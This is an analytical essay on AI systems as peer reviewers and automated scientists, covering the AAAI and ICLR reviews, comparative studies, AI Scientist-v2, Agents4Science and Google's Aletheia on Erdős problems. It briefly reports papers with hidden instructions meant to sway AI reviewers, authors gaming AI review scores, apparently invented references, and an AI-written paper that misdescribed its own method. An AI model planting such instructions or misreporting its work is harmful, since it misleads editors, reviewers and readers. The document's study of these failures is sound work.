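- Presentation: whether a researcher could follow it.
- Evaluations: whether the comparisons, data and statistics were adequate. The model could run code to check them.
- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs and algorithms held up, again with code available.
- Significance: how the work compared with earlier papers, which the model looked for on the web.

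GPT-5 drafted a review from its findings, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. A second model then looked for reviews that revealed an author's identity or contained offensive or biased language, and the organisers read the ones it flagged. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. At two hours a review, one extra human review of each paper would have taken about 46,000 hours.

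AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) states that the AI system gave no scores, ratings or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. It also states that people still made the subjective judgments about submissions with cutting-edge concepts or controversial findings.

The AI review could still influence decisions. AAAI rejects weak papers after a first phase of review, and in that phase senior committee members had the AI review and at least two human reviews. Only authors whose papers passed that phase could reply to their reviews, so authors rejected early could not correct the AI's mistakes. In a survey afterwards, 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. If that share held for two human reviewers on every paper, the system changed about 6,300 readings, though nobody knows how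 many of those changes were for the better.

GPT-5 was instructed to judge a paper's significance only against work published at leading venues and to disregard preprints, which matters particularly for unprecedented claims. This kept the many unreviewed papers out of the comparison, but machine-learning researchers usually post preprints first. A strange result supported so far only by other preprints would have looked more isolated than it was, and a paper that repeated someone's preprint would have looked more original. The model's knowledge also stopped in September 2024, almost a year before the papers arrived.

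### What authors and reviewers thought of it

The survey drew 5,834 responses, each rating one human or AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents also rated them as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

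These pooled figures need some care because the mix of raters differed between human and AI reviews. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews, while reviewers and chairs supplied about 71% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors who have just read a hostile human review tend to rate it harshly. When Biswas and colleagues analysed the groups separately, the AI's advantages were consistently smaller among reviewers and chairs than among authors.

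Among the reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. One author, who liked the system overall, thought it could fail to recognise "the novelty of work that deviates slightly from mainstream approaches".

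Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers with known faults. They took 120 accepted papers from the previous year's conference, had a language model insert 783 errors, one at a time, and counted how many the reviews identified. The full system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. The significance stage had found 53%, but the system dropped some of its findings when compiling the final review.

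This test measures how often the system detects a real fault, but not how often it reports a serious fault in a sound paper. Triage requires both rates, because such false reports would cause sound papers to be rejected.

### Unlabelled reviews at ICLR

ICLR also received AI-written reviews, although it had not requested them. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 paper and asked for help on social media. Pangram, whose detector *Organization Science* used, investigated. It estimated that AI had written 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews entirely and had played some part in more than half, according to Boos (2026) in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*.

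That makes about 15,900 AI-written reviews, which, unlike AAAI's, included scores. ICLR papers received about four reviews each. If the AI-written reviews were distributed randomly across papers, 61% of papers had at least one, and about 20% had two or more.

Some of these reviewers may have read the paper and let a model write up their opinion, and a detector can't distinguish their reviews from those of people who never read it. ICLR (2026) required reviewers to disclose AI use and held them responsible for what they submitted. Because detectors make mistakes, it ran two and told area chairs, the senior people who weigh the reviews, only about reviews that both flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. The conference accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%.

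NeurIPS's 2026 experiment randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with an AI they can question freely, or with an AI that guides the conversation. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. This can show whether AI help improves reviews, though better reviews don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

### How good the criticisms are

The most careful comparison of AI and human reviewers comes from the natural sciences. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' published reviews and from three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could search the web and open each paper's supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it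 was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on that paper. The other two models scored about the same as the best human. All three AI reviewers raised more significant points than that reviewer but were correct less often (82–86% compared with 92%).

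Kim and colleagues limited each AI to five criticisms per paper and think this made the test stricter. The limit could also have helped the AIs, because a reviewer with only five points to make will leave out the trivial ones. The best human reviewers had no limit, and the scientists gave full marks to 544 of their criticisms and 259 of GPT-5.2's.

The scientists complained most often that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for lacking the detail outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that the detail stays inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release it. The scientists also complained that AI reviewers reported things missing that were in the paper, sometimes in a long supplementary file.

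King and Worthington reached a much stronger conclusion in October 2026, that AI reviews were better than expert human reviews on every criterion, by wide margins. They used 124 papers that academics had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to review drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with purpose-built instructions and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without being told which was which, and former journal editors compared a sample. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate.

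#### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google built its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) mainly to find objective errors, and it doesn't rank papers. One agent divides a paper into sections and gives the harder ones more computing time. Other agents examine each section in depth, and a final agent combines their reports and checks them against web search results. In a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs, PAT, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 26 of the errors. A single request to the same model found 16.

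Google also offered an earlier version, running on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, to authors preparing papers for ICML and for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Over 90% of the authors who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful. About 12% of respondents at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a theoretical gap that took more than an hour to fix. But only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and Jayaram and colleagues write that the tool's remaining faults include falsely claiming that a proof is wrong.

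An author can tolerate false alarms, because checking one takes an hour or two and a real error caught in time may save the paper. Using the same reports to screen papers would be much riskier. Suppose 10% of papers contain a serious error, and a tool catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the sound papers. Two-thirds of the papers it flagged would be sound. The 20% is hypothetical, because every paper in Google's test contained an error, so the test could not measure how often the tool flags sound papers.

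#### Why the results differ

| Study | AI reviewer | Compared with | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 | Conference reviewers | Authors and committee members |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Reviewers for *Nature* journals | 45 scientists in matching subfields |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Well-paid reviewers | GPT-5.5 and former editors |
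| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No human reviewers | Authors, and known errors |

Newer models explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Kim and colleagues turned their study into an automatic benchmark and ran later models on it. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 raised 27% of the best human criticisms, down from 32% for GPT-5.2, though fewer of its own points were poor.

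The standard of correctness matters more. King and Worthington checked each review's claims against the manuscript. GPT-5.2's complaint about the particle physics paper would probably have passed that check because the details were missing, but it took a specialist to know that their absence was normal. Claude Opus 4.8 also worked from the manuscript alone, so it could not lose track of code or supplementary files. King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons at medical journals that also disagree, one favouring human reviewers over ChatGPT and the other favouring AI.

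The evidence that AI can write useful reviews is now strong, and the newest models may well write better ones than most people do. But these studies measured the quality of criticism, and none tested whether the papers an AI would reject deserved rejection. All 82 papers in Kim's study had already been published, and rapidPeer's reviewers had instructions not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal.

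### Agreement among AI reviewers

If AI reviewers chose which papers people read, their independence from one another would matter as much as their skill. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of these pairs of criticisms, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

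Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. The human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average and the AI reviews 4.2, and longer lists produce more pairs that don't match. After adjusting for length, an AI's criticism matches about 0.9 of another AI's points, compared with about 0.3 between humans. AI reviewers therefore repeat one another about three times as much as people do. That is still a lot for models from three competing companies, though their identical instructions may have made their reviews more similar.

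There are signs that AI reviewers share preferences as well as criticisms. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that reviewers built on different models all scored AI-written papers above human-written ones. In the 15 matched pairs where the scores differed most, human judges chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33%.

Resubmission would help less if journals' AI reviewers shared the same errors, as the earlier example of five journals shows. With a pass mark of 2, a correct unprecedented claim had a 6.7% chance of passing at one journal and about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five, assuming that half of the variance in its score carried over from one journal to the next. If all five journals used similar AI reviewers and 90% of the variance carried over, the chance over five attempts would be about 12%. If they used the same model with the same instructions,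 and it always gave the claim the same score, the chance would stay at 6.7% however often the author tried.

Wrong familiar claims also become less likely to pass, by about the same proportion. At 90%, their chance of passing at least once in five attempts falls from 8% to under 5%. An editor facing a company that automatically resubmits everything might welcome that. But someone with a correct but strange paper loses resubmission as the best remedy for a bad verdict.

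Boos proposes a screen in which three AI models running on a health journal's own computers would score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on method, statistics, clarity and citations. By default, the models could send a paper back for revision but could not make a final rejection. Authors could agree in advance to let the models reject their paper before any person had seen it, if at least two models scored it below 3.5 on the same criterion.

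Boos requires two votes so that one model's mistake can't fail a paper on its own. If each model wrongly marked down 10% of sound papers on a criterion, and the mistakes were independent, two or more models would wrongly mark down the same paper in only 2.8% of cases. If the models always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 10%, and the extra votes wouldn't help. The models would also have to be small enough to run locally. Boos cites a test of five open models on 200 transplantation manuscripts, in which the best setup put 35% of them in the correct quartile for journal quality, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

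Mixing human and AI reviewers avoids most of the problem. An AI's criticisms matched a human reviewer's in 5.1% of pairs, only slightly more often than two humans' criticisms matched each other, so replacing one human reviewer with one AI barely reduces a panel's variety. Three AI reviewers together looked at most of the same parts of a paper as the human reviewers but made fewer than half of their specific criticisms. AAAI's use of a single AI review alongside human ones was therefore sensible. A fifth of ICLR papers may have had two or more AI-written reviews. Those papers were worse off, because their area chairs could easily have mistaken two similar reviews for independent agreement.

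The shared errors that Kim's scientists described mainly affect fields with unusual customs. Every AI reviewer might make the same complaint about any similar paper from CERN, no matter how conventional its result is.

### How AI reviewers treat novelty

King and Worthington cite Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, for the worry that AI reviewers fail to reward novelty. The study's finding was slightly different, in that its eight models readily praised papers for novelty but rarely criticised them for lacking it.

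Shin and colleagues had models including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 review 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024, then compared the subjects of their criticisms with those in the area chairs' summaries. People criticised papers fairly evenly for validity, novelty and clarity, whereas the models concentrated on validity. The best model's criticisms matched the experts' in subject only modestly (0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). These models are now old. The study also left out accepted papers, because ICLR had kept only their revised versions. It therefore can't show whether the models praised original papers more than unoriginal ones.

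Two other tests had similar results. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) found that AI review systems rated novelty more favorably than human reviewers did. It also found that a system built to compare a paper with earlier work agreed with human reviewers on novelty more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. In *NovBench* (2026), the models based their praise almost entirely on the papers' own claims about their contributions, and tended to exaggerate those claims. The general-purpose model in that comparison was again GPT-4o.

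A screen like this would favour authors who advertise their originality, whereas the medical school's evaluators marked down the most novel grant proposals.

But as in the journal studies, a "novel" paper here need not be surprising, and a model can praise its novelty without believing anything unlikely. An unprecedented claim is harder to accept. If AI reviewers do mark such claims down, the penalty would probably appear in their comments on validity, as a demand for more evidence or suspicion of an error. Shin and colleagues counted comments by subject without checking whether they were right, so they could not have detected such a penalty.

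*LLM-REVal* comes closest to an audit of rejects. It identified papers that AI reviewers repeatedly rejected and looked up their scores from human reviewers. Those scores were around 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted one of the papers in 2024. This is evidence of false rejection only if the human reviewers were right, and such middling scores suggest they were unsure. The comparison also doesn't show whether the papers were unusual.

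A better test would need few resources to run. Researchers could pair results that surprised their field and later held up with equally surprising results that failed, then have models trained before the outcomes were known score both. This would measure comparison (c), whether a screen can distinguish correct unprecedented claims from wrong ones. The hard part would be finding enough surprising results that held up.

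### Scores that authors can influence

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed, using real submissions to ICLR 2025, that authors can also sway AI reviewers' scores without improving the science. Manipulation damages a screen more than ordinary polish does, because it can lift a claim over any pass mark. In the worked illustration, suppose manipulation makes some of the wrong claims certain to pass and the rest score as before. At a pass mark of 2, manipulating 4.5% of the wrong claims makes wrong claims as a group pass more often than correct unprecedented ones. At a pass mark of 3, manipulating 0.5% is enough, or about 45 papers out of 9,000.

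Gaming AI reviewers is a worse problem when venues share a model, because a method that works at one venue may work at all the others. Papers accepted this way take some of their places from honest authors, who don't use such methods.

For its 2027 meeting, AAAI lists attempts to manipulate its review system as punishable ethics violations, along with submitting near-duplicate papers to get extra chances at acceptance. This should deter researchers with reputations to protect, but it will do less to stop people who submit under names they are willing to abandon.

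## Papers by automated scientists at workshops

In early 2025, a workshop at ICLR reviewed three papers that an automated scientist had written from start to finish. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran the trial with researchers from the universities of British Columbia and Oxford. Reviewers scored one of the three above the workshop's usual bar for acceptance.

### From a topic to a manuscript

AI Scientist-v2 is a program that passes work between several language models. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), people give the program a broad topic. A model then writes research proposals, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments, and searches a database of published papers to check that nobody has already done the same thing.

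The experiments run in four stages. The system gets a minimal version working, tunes its settings, carries out the main plan, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter. Within each stage it makes many attempts, each time writing code, running it and plotting the results. A model that can read images checks the plots for faults, such as missing labels. If the code crashes or a plot fails this check, the system may try to repair the attempt; otherwise, it may try to improve it. At the end of the stage, a model picks the most promising attempt, and the next stage starts from it.

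A model then writes the paper, adds citations from the database and revises the text to fit the page limit. One paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the account of the project published in *Nature* a year after the trial.

The project also has its own AI reviewer, though people chose the papers for the workshop. On ICLR papers from 2025, the AI reviewer rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted and accepted 52% of those it had rejected. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, one committee rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted and accepted 17% of those the other rejected. If scores are normally distributed, both sets of rates imply a power of about 0.9, so the AI reviewer sorted papers about as well as a committee but was much more lenient. If 10% of a batch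 deserved acceptance, it would pass 55% of the batch, and about 85% of the papers it passed would deserve rejection.

### How people chose the three papers

The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually for preliminary work. This one accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

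Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about 20 ideas. They then changed the instructions to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more. They picked three of these roughly 40 ideas, based on how well they fitted the theme and how interesting they might be. The system ran the full process several times for each idea and wrote a complete manuscript each time. The team read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea, without editing the text, code or figures.

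Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), described the human role as choosing the topic and picking three papers. Lu and colleagues later wrote that they had filtered the outputs by hand at every stage, looking for ideas that matched the workshop's topic, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and proper formatting. Most reviewers don't check the code against the idea, so these papers had passed a fairly demanding screen before they reached the workshop.

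Yamada and colleagues don't say how many manuscripts the system wrote in all. They wanted to know whether it could produce at least one paper that survived review, and they left the success rate for later work. They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' papers are ready to submit. That is a fair defence for the question they asked, but people who quote "one in three" are usually talking about how often the system succeeds.

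#### The rate across everything generated

Suppose the system wrote five manuscripts for each of the three ideas, and each had the same chance p of passing review. Suppose also that the team always recognised a manuscript that would pass if there was one among the five. The chance that the chosen manuscript passes is then

1 − (1 − p)^5

p has to be about 8% for this to equal one in three. With ten manuscripts for each idea, p would be about 4%. If the team had chosen no better than at random, p would be 33%.

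These rates apply only to the three chosen ideas. If none of the other 37 could have led to a passing paper, running all 40 ideas five times would have produced 200 manuscripts, of which about one would have passed, a rate of 0.6%. The published result is therefore consistent with any rate from 0.6% to 33%, before allowing for chance. Chance matters a great deal with only three papers, since even if the team had drawn them at random, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

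Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can also inflate such results by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances. Sakana AI, however, published the scores of the two papers that failed, and Lu and colleagues say that they submitted to no other venue.

### What the reviewers made of them

The three papers were among 43 that the workshop reviewed. The organisers told reviewers that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them decline to review such papers. The scores, out of 10, come from Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*, a public archive of the trial.

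| Subject of the paper | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Difficulties in detecting crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions. At a 70% acceptance rate, about two of every three ordinary submissions would be accepted. The system therefore did slightly worse than a typical author, though three papers are too few to be sure.

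Sakana AI withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers and ICLR's leadership before submitting. The withdrawal was meant to avoid setting a precedent for publishing AI-written research before the field had agreed on rules for it. Because the organisers knew the paper would be withdrawn, they skipped the final decision stage, when they could still have rejected it. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

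#### Faults the makers found

The paper tested a penalty on large changes in a network's internal representation as the network read an arithmetic expression one symbol at a time. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar symbols, but the paper reported that it didn't.

Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. This seriously weakens a negative result about generalisation. If 57% of the test expressions had also appeared in training, and the network already got those right, a method that raised accuracy on new expressions by ten points would have raised overall test accuracy by only about four. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether the penalty helps, though the penalty may still be useless.

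The paper also had smaller faults. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and the text contradicted another graph, which showed one network clearly outperforming a second. The paper cited a 2016 source for the LSTM, a standard network for sequences, instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. The team thought this paper was good enough for a workshop, but that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

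Yamada and colleagues also warned that the paper's wording could mislead readers about the penalty. It suggested that the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence, but the code applied it to the representations of the input symbols. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 mistakenly summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state, and reported a confidence of 4 out of 5. A reviewer who gave it a 6 reported a confidence of 2, which on ICLR's scale means they quite likely missed central parts of the paper. The third reviewer didn't answer the team's request to publish the review.

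One of the two published reviews approved a method that the paper hadn't tested, and the other came from someone who wasn't sure they had understood it. The reviewers sensibly asked for a reason why the penalty should work and for experiments on other kinds of network. A reader can raise those objections from the text alone, but someone would have had to open the code to find the overlap. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma treats the trial more as evidence that checking has become the bottleneck than as a milestone for AI, and the two published reviews support that reading.

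### Agents4Science 2025

Most journals and conferences don't allow an AI system to be an author. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the web page of an online conference held that October, argues that this ban encourages researchers to hide what AI contributed. The conference therefore required every paper to have an AI system as its main author, and used AI reviewers for the first round of screening.

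Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that Agents4Science received 315 papers. The organisers desk-rejected 62 because they were incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert who hadn't seen the AI reviews then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The committee accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions and 61% of those reviewed by an expert.

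The three AI reviewers had the same instructions but very different standards.

| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score, on the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A paper could pass the threshold for expert review with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the other two reviewers. Gemini couldn't give more than 6, so if it differed from the experts almost entirely by scoring higher, the experts must have given the 79 papers an average of less than 3.3, well below that threshold. Gemini called one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the favorable results.

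The organisers had adjusted the reviewers' instructions until their scores matched human scores on past ICLR papers as closely as possible. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a screen, but if ICLR's human reviewers penalise unfamiliar work, the screen's scores would include the same penalty.

No human expert reviewed the other 174 complete papers. The organisers made all the submissions and reviews public, so auditing the rejects would be unusually easy. If nine of the 174 deserved acceptance, a random sample of 50 would have a 96% chance of containing at least one. Many of the papers are about machine learning. Finding reviewers for 50 would take some effort, but far less than an audit at a journal would.

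#### Errors and missing ideas

A program searched the web for every reference in every submission. It matched all the references in only 111 papers, about 44%. The rest each had at least one reference that might be invented, though some of the unmatched references may be real but hard to find. On arXiv, an invented reference can now lead to a year's suspension. Another check found two papers with hidden instructions meant to sway the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

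The AI reviewers caught real mistakes. All three noticed that a medical paper named one gene as its best biomarker in one place and a different gene in another. One reviewer found a statistic that differed between the text and a table.

Authors also had to disclose how much of each stage AI had done. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. The acceptance rate was therefore about 12% for these fully automated papers and 21% for the rest. Only about seven of the accepted papers were fully automated, so the gap could be chance. Researchers who stay involved may also be better at choosing what to submit.

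Authors and human reviewers both complained about a lack of originality. Some authors wrote that their models had trouble going beyond the templates they were given, and reviewers found some of the work technically correct but uncreative.

### Newer systems and harder judges

Two other systems have papers at main conferences, but with more human help. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the reviewers. The 2026 artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), named after the system that did parts of the research, describes the ALIFE paper as the work of human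 researchers using a tool, because people checked it thoroughly and edited the text. The researchers submitted no other papers to ALIFE, so this one was not a success picked from several submissions, but its acceptance is little evidence of what the system could do alone.

It is much clearer how many problems Google's ScientistTwo attempted. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that the system beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 problems taken from recent papers at leading venues, by 25% on average. The team reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, compared each paper's method with its code, and found no invented references among 1,814. These checks cover several of the faults in the workshop paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that people supplied the problems, datasets and measures of success. The system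 therefore did not have to decide which questions were worth asking.

ScientistTwo's papers also scored higher on average than accepted ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025 papers, but the scores came from two AI reviewers. *ScientistTwo* bases the ICLR average on only five accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues found that one of the reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient of the review tools they tried. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts later rejected outright. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own.

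Those outright rejections came from the hardest test so far. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two human-written papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use, and asked original authors to grade the results, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. An author who has worked on a question for months can judge an answer much better than a reviewer with a few hours.

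The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on the questions. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may well do better. By contrast, ScientistTwo did well on set problems with a number to beat. Together, these results suggest that in mid-2026 automated scientists were much better at answering well-defined questions than open ones.

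### Competent work of a familiar kind

Probably no reviewer in these trials had to judge an unprecedented claim. The successful workshop paper reported that a plausible penalty doesn't help, and the workshop was devoted to negative results of that kind. ScientistTwo's claims are improvements on published scores. A few of the 253 papers at Agents4Science may have contradicted what their fields believe, but Bianchi and colleagues mention none, and the complaints about creativity suggest that the work was conventional. The trials show that familiar work, some of it seriously flawed, can pass a screen, but they provide no evidence on how a correct but very strange paper would do.

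An agent could also drop such a claim long before a reviewer saw it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within the first ten hours. The agents then spent days on safer and weaker claims. Nobody knows whether any of the abandoned hypotheses were right, but the tests were too weak to show that they were wrong.

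AI Scientist-v2 has a similar weakness. A longer version of the *Nature* paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), says that the system combines known ideas well but shows no sign of producing a hypothesis that would overturn a field. It also lacks what researchers call taste, the ability to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. At the end of each stage, the system keeps the attempt that a model rates highest. An attempt with a real but puzzling result could easily look like a failed run.

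The makers also made their own selection, choosing three ideas from 40. If this had worked like the screen in the worked illustration, it would have kept about 40% of the correct familiar ideas and 11% of the correct unprecedented ones. One of their criteria was fit with the workshop's theme, which is sensible for a workshop but unrelated to whether an idea is correct.

The longer version also describes the closest thing to a lost discovery in this work. The AI Scientist once proposed an idea very similar to one that a human team, DeMoss and colleagues, later published in a physics journal to some acclaim. Sakana AI has released the AI's proposal among its papers. This is a single anecdote from the system's makers, who add that the human team carried out the idea better. Readers may have been right to pass over the AI's version, even though its idea was good.

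## A Google agent's answers to 700 Erdős problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a team led by Google DeepMind (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what became of 700 problems that an AI agent attempted in December 2025, nearly all without success. Yamada and colleagues, by contrast, didn't say how many manuscripts AI Scientist-v2 wrote before one impressed a workshop's reviewers.

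The problems come from the papers and letters of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means only that, roughly, at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten "open" problems whose published solutions GPT-5 found, and notes that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on such problems.

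### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The agent, called Aletheia, writes ordinary mathematical prose rather than code for a proof checker. One part drafts a solution, a second (the verifier) looks for faults, and a third revises the draft. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit. All three parts run on Google's Gemini model. According to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a separate checking step helps because the model then recognises flaws it overlooked while writing.

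The verifier approved answers to 212 problems, still too many for the few specialists available. A larger group of mathematicians, most of them working outside their own fields, therefore graded the answers first, accepting less reliable judgments for the sake of speed. They passed 27 on to the specialists, who consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

| Stage | Answers left |
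|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Approved by Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Kept after quick grading, mostly by non-specialists | 27 |
| Correct in the sense Erdős intended | 13 |
| Not found in earlier literature | 4 |

The graders could mark 200 of the 212 answers right or wrong. The other 12 were ambiguous, sometimes because the question was open-ended. Of the 200, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one.

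The number of new solutions kept falling. It was nine before the specialists finished searching the literature. When the study first appeared in January 2026, it listed five new solutions and eight old ones, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, repeats those figures. A revision on 5 February moved one more solution from new to old.

The verifier saved labour. People graded about 16 answers for each of the 13 good ones. If they had graded an answer to every problem, the number would have been up to 54 for each good one, or fewer if some of the answers the verifier didn't approve were also good.

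But the verifier's approval was much weaker evidence of correctness here than on easier material. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. On the Erdős problems, only 31.5% of its solutions were technically correct. The odds that a returned solution was correct therefore fell from better than four to one in favour to more than two to one against. A verifier that was equally good on both sets would produce this drop if the ratio of correct to wrong drafts were about ten times lower on the Erdős problems. The verifier may also be worse at judging research mathematics, and the published figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

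### Where the experts' time went

Feng and colleagues found that the last step, not checking the logic, was the longest and most arduous. In that step, specialists worked out whether an answer was already in the literature and whether it addressed the problem Erdős had in mind. They don't report how many hours this took.

Aletheia misread some problems because it didn't have the conventions set out on Bloom's site. It often chose a valid but unintended meaning for a technical term, such as "completeness", which has a strong and a weak version. In other cases the problem as written was too easy, because the website had copied it wrongly or Erdős had left out a condition.

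The quick grading must have rejected at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers, since only 27 answers of any kind survived it. Most of the 36 presumably answered the wrong question. But this means that non-specialists, working fast, often had to judge whether an answer addressed the intended question, which specialists later found the hardest judgment to make. A short, surprising answer to a decades-old question looks like a misreading, and here it usually was one, but a grader who learns to expect that will sometimes reject an answer that is right.

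The earlier solutions turned up in odd places:

- Erdős-1089: two mathematicians had answered it in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked.
- Erdős-397: almost the same question appeared in the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commenter on a problem-solving forum had called it "too easy".
- Erdős-333: the answer follows from a 1977 theorem by Erdős himself and a co-author, published before he posed the question.
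- Erdős-935: Wouter van Doorn, a regular on the site, had posted the same construction under a different problem number 12 days before Aletheia's run began.

For the answers that Aletheia seemed to have found independently, the team also read its logs to see whether it had opened the earlier source. It hadn't opened van Doorn's comment, which was too recent to be in the model's training data. The answer that matches the 1981 remark is more suspicious, because a sequel to the paper containing that remark comes up repeatedly in the log. Feng and colleagues use "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces something from its training without credit.

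A search like this can only lower the count of new results, because an earlier solution may exist even if the search doesn't find it. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already discovered all four remaining solutions but never thought them worth publishing.

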